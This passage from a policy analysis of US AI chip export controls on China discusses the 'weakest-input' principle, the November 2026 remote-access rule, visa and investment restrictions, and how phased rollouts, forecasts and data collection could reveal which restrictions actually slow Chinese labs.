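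Keeping tool controls but dropping chip controls, as ITIF's position suggests, would do little to slow Chinese labs in the short run, since they could buy Nvidia's chips. But it would keep China dependent on Nvidia, so Washington could cut off the supply later. That option is valuable only if Washington would use it and Chinese companies had not stockpiled enough chips by then to manage without new ones.

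### What follows if the weakest input sets the pace

Taken literally, ARI's weakest-input principle means that only the restriction on China's scarcest input slows its labs, and that Washington could drop the others without speeding those labs up until another input became the scarcest. If chips are the scarcest input, the investment rule and the visa restrictions add nothing to the effect of the chip controls. No American restriction limits electricity in China, which consumes about twice as much of it as the United States.

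ARI's recommendations concern American weaknesses more than Chinese ones. It wants the United States to lead in energy, data and talent as well as chips. It would raise the caps on visas for skilled workers and replace sweeping security holds on Chinese scientists with individual checks. Its principle is most persuasive here, because visa restrictions make an American input scarcer while leaving more researchers for Chinese labs to hire. On the available figures, broad visa restrictions are the hardest to justify as a way of slowing Chinese AI. A government could still keep checks on people with military ties, since their purpose is to prevent espionage.

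The November rule fits the weakest-input view if chips are still China's scarcest input. If Chinese labs now lack good training environments or experienced engineers more than they lack chips, ARI's principle implies that the rule will achieve little. The labs' statements and Tencent's purchases suggest that chips are still the scarcest input, at least for the large companies.

### How a government could learn more

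Washington has made its own policies hard to evaluate. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* counts eight major actions in the December 2024 package. The November 2026 rule also combined several changes, and it came ten months after Washington had loosened its policy on the H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticises that earlier decision for creating ambiguity. If the government had introduced the parts of the November rule six months apart, analysts could at least have looked for a separate change after each.

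Officials could also state in advance what they expect a rule to do. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, the officials who designed the 2022 controls underestimated how far Chinese developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips, and relied too much on limiting the speed of connections between chips. Written forecasts would have exposed these errors sooner. The stated purpose of the November rule is to undermine the ability of companies from China and other restricted countries to train advanced models with American chips, but the rule's summary gives no amount or date. Officials might instead predict, for example, that labs renting chips abroad will take three months longer between major models by the end of 2027, while those with their own data centres keep their usual pace.

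Phasing in a rule by country or company would create a comparison group. The AI Diffusion Rule would have varied limits by country, keeping a middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department could have required licences for Malaysia at once and for Thailand six months later. If Chinese customers moved from Malaysia to Thailand, officials would learn how easily one location replaces another, but not how much Chinese labs would slow down if they lost both.

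Phasing by lab has the opposite problem, because there are so few labs. Suppose the government chose three of China's six leading developers at random to lose their foreign rentals first. There are 20 ways to choose three labs from six, so even if the rule had no effect, there would be a 1-in-20 chance that the chosen three were the three slowest that year. The experiment could detect only a very large and consistent effect. There are more data-centre operators, so staggering their deadlines would be a better way to study chip rentals, though not model quality.

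More data would help even without an experiment, since King's highest estimate of the American compute that China rents is more than ten times the lowest. The November rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China to identify their end users. It also exempts American companies that file monthly reports from the new licences for the five countries, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. If the government also collected the number of chip-hours each Chinese customer used every month, it could compare them with later model releases. The count should include American sites, because Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. ARI similarly proposes tracking each month how many AI researchers work at each major lab and how many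 move between countries.

### Why a government might not wait

Learning what each restriction does takes time, and companies can use that time to prepare. A plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked in August 2024, four months before it took effect, and CSIS's sources say that Huawei stockpiled at least a year's supply. A published timetable for staggered restrictions would also give companies time to stockpile. Loosening restrictions one at a time gives buyers less reason to stockpile, unless they expect Washington to reimpose them.

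Overlapping restrictions also protect against a mistaken diagnosis. In the earlier example with perfect complements, access controls had no last-in effect because compute was already the tighter limit. If smugglers restored all the lost compute, the access controls would hold progress to 60 units a year instead of 100. With a 30% chance of that happening, keeping the controls would prevent an average of 12 units of progress a year (0.3 × 40), even though dropping them would have no immediate effect.

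Testing restrictions one at a time can lead a government to drop two that work. If chip controls and access controls each cut their input in half, China would regain nothing from the lifting of either one alone, because the other input would still be scarce, but it would regain 50 units if both were lifted. The safe procedure is to drop one and then measure the other again before deciding whether to keep it.

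Keeping a restriction in case another one fails has drawbacks, and this reasoning could justify keeping any restriction forever. It is strongest for restrictions that do little harm and would have a large effect if another one failed. The companies' safeguards against distillation fit that description fairly well. Broad visa limits don't, because they would deprive the United States of researchers even if every other restriction worked.

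### A decision with two possible effects

Suppose a restriction costs the United States $2 billion a year, and its last-in effect is equally likely to be zero or six months of extra lag. The government values each month of lag at $1 billion a year. The table shows the net value of each choice in billions of dollars a year.

| Choice | If the effect is zero | If it is six months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
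| Keep the restriction | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Drop it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the effect, then choose | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the government has to decide now, it should keep the restriction, even though it has a 50% chance of doing nothing. The government should drop the restriction if the chance of a large effect falls below one in three (2 ÷ 6), or if a month of lag is worth less than about $0.67 billion. Two officials who agree about the evidence could therefore still disagree about the restriction if they value delay differently.

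Learning the true effect would be worth another $1 billion a year on average. The government could test it by lifting the restriction for a quarter of the supply for one year, which would save $0.5 billion in costs. If the effect is large, the trial would also give up 1.5 months of lag, worth $1.5 billion a year. Chips sold during the trial would stay in use, so suppose this loss lasts three years and totals $4.5 billion. The trial then gains $0.5 billion if the restriction does nothing and loses $4 billion if it works, an average loss of $1.75 billion. The government would have to use the answer for almost two years afterwards to recover that loss.

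That is a long time in AI, because the scarcest input may have changed by then. Chinese start-ups, for example, went from struggling to raise money to attracting more than enough investors within about a year. The trial might also be inconclusive, because a new model can take many months to train.

If the loss lasted only one year, the average cost of the trial would fall to $0.25 billion, and three months of use would repay it. Trials are therefore better suited to restrictions that a government can reimpose without lasting damage. The investment rule is a good candidate because American money would now add little to what Chinese labs can raise elsewhere, although Congress might have to agree to a trial. A trial that released large numbers of advanced chips would be much riskier because Washington couldn't take back chips that had already been delivered.
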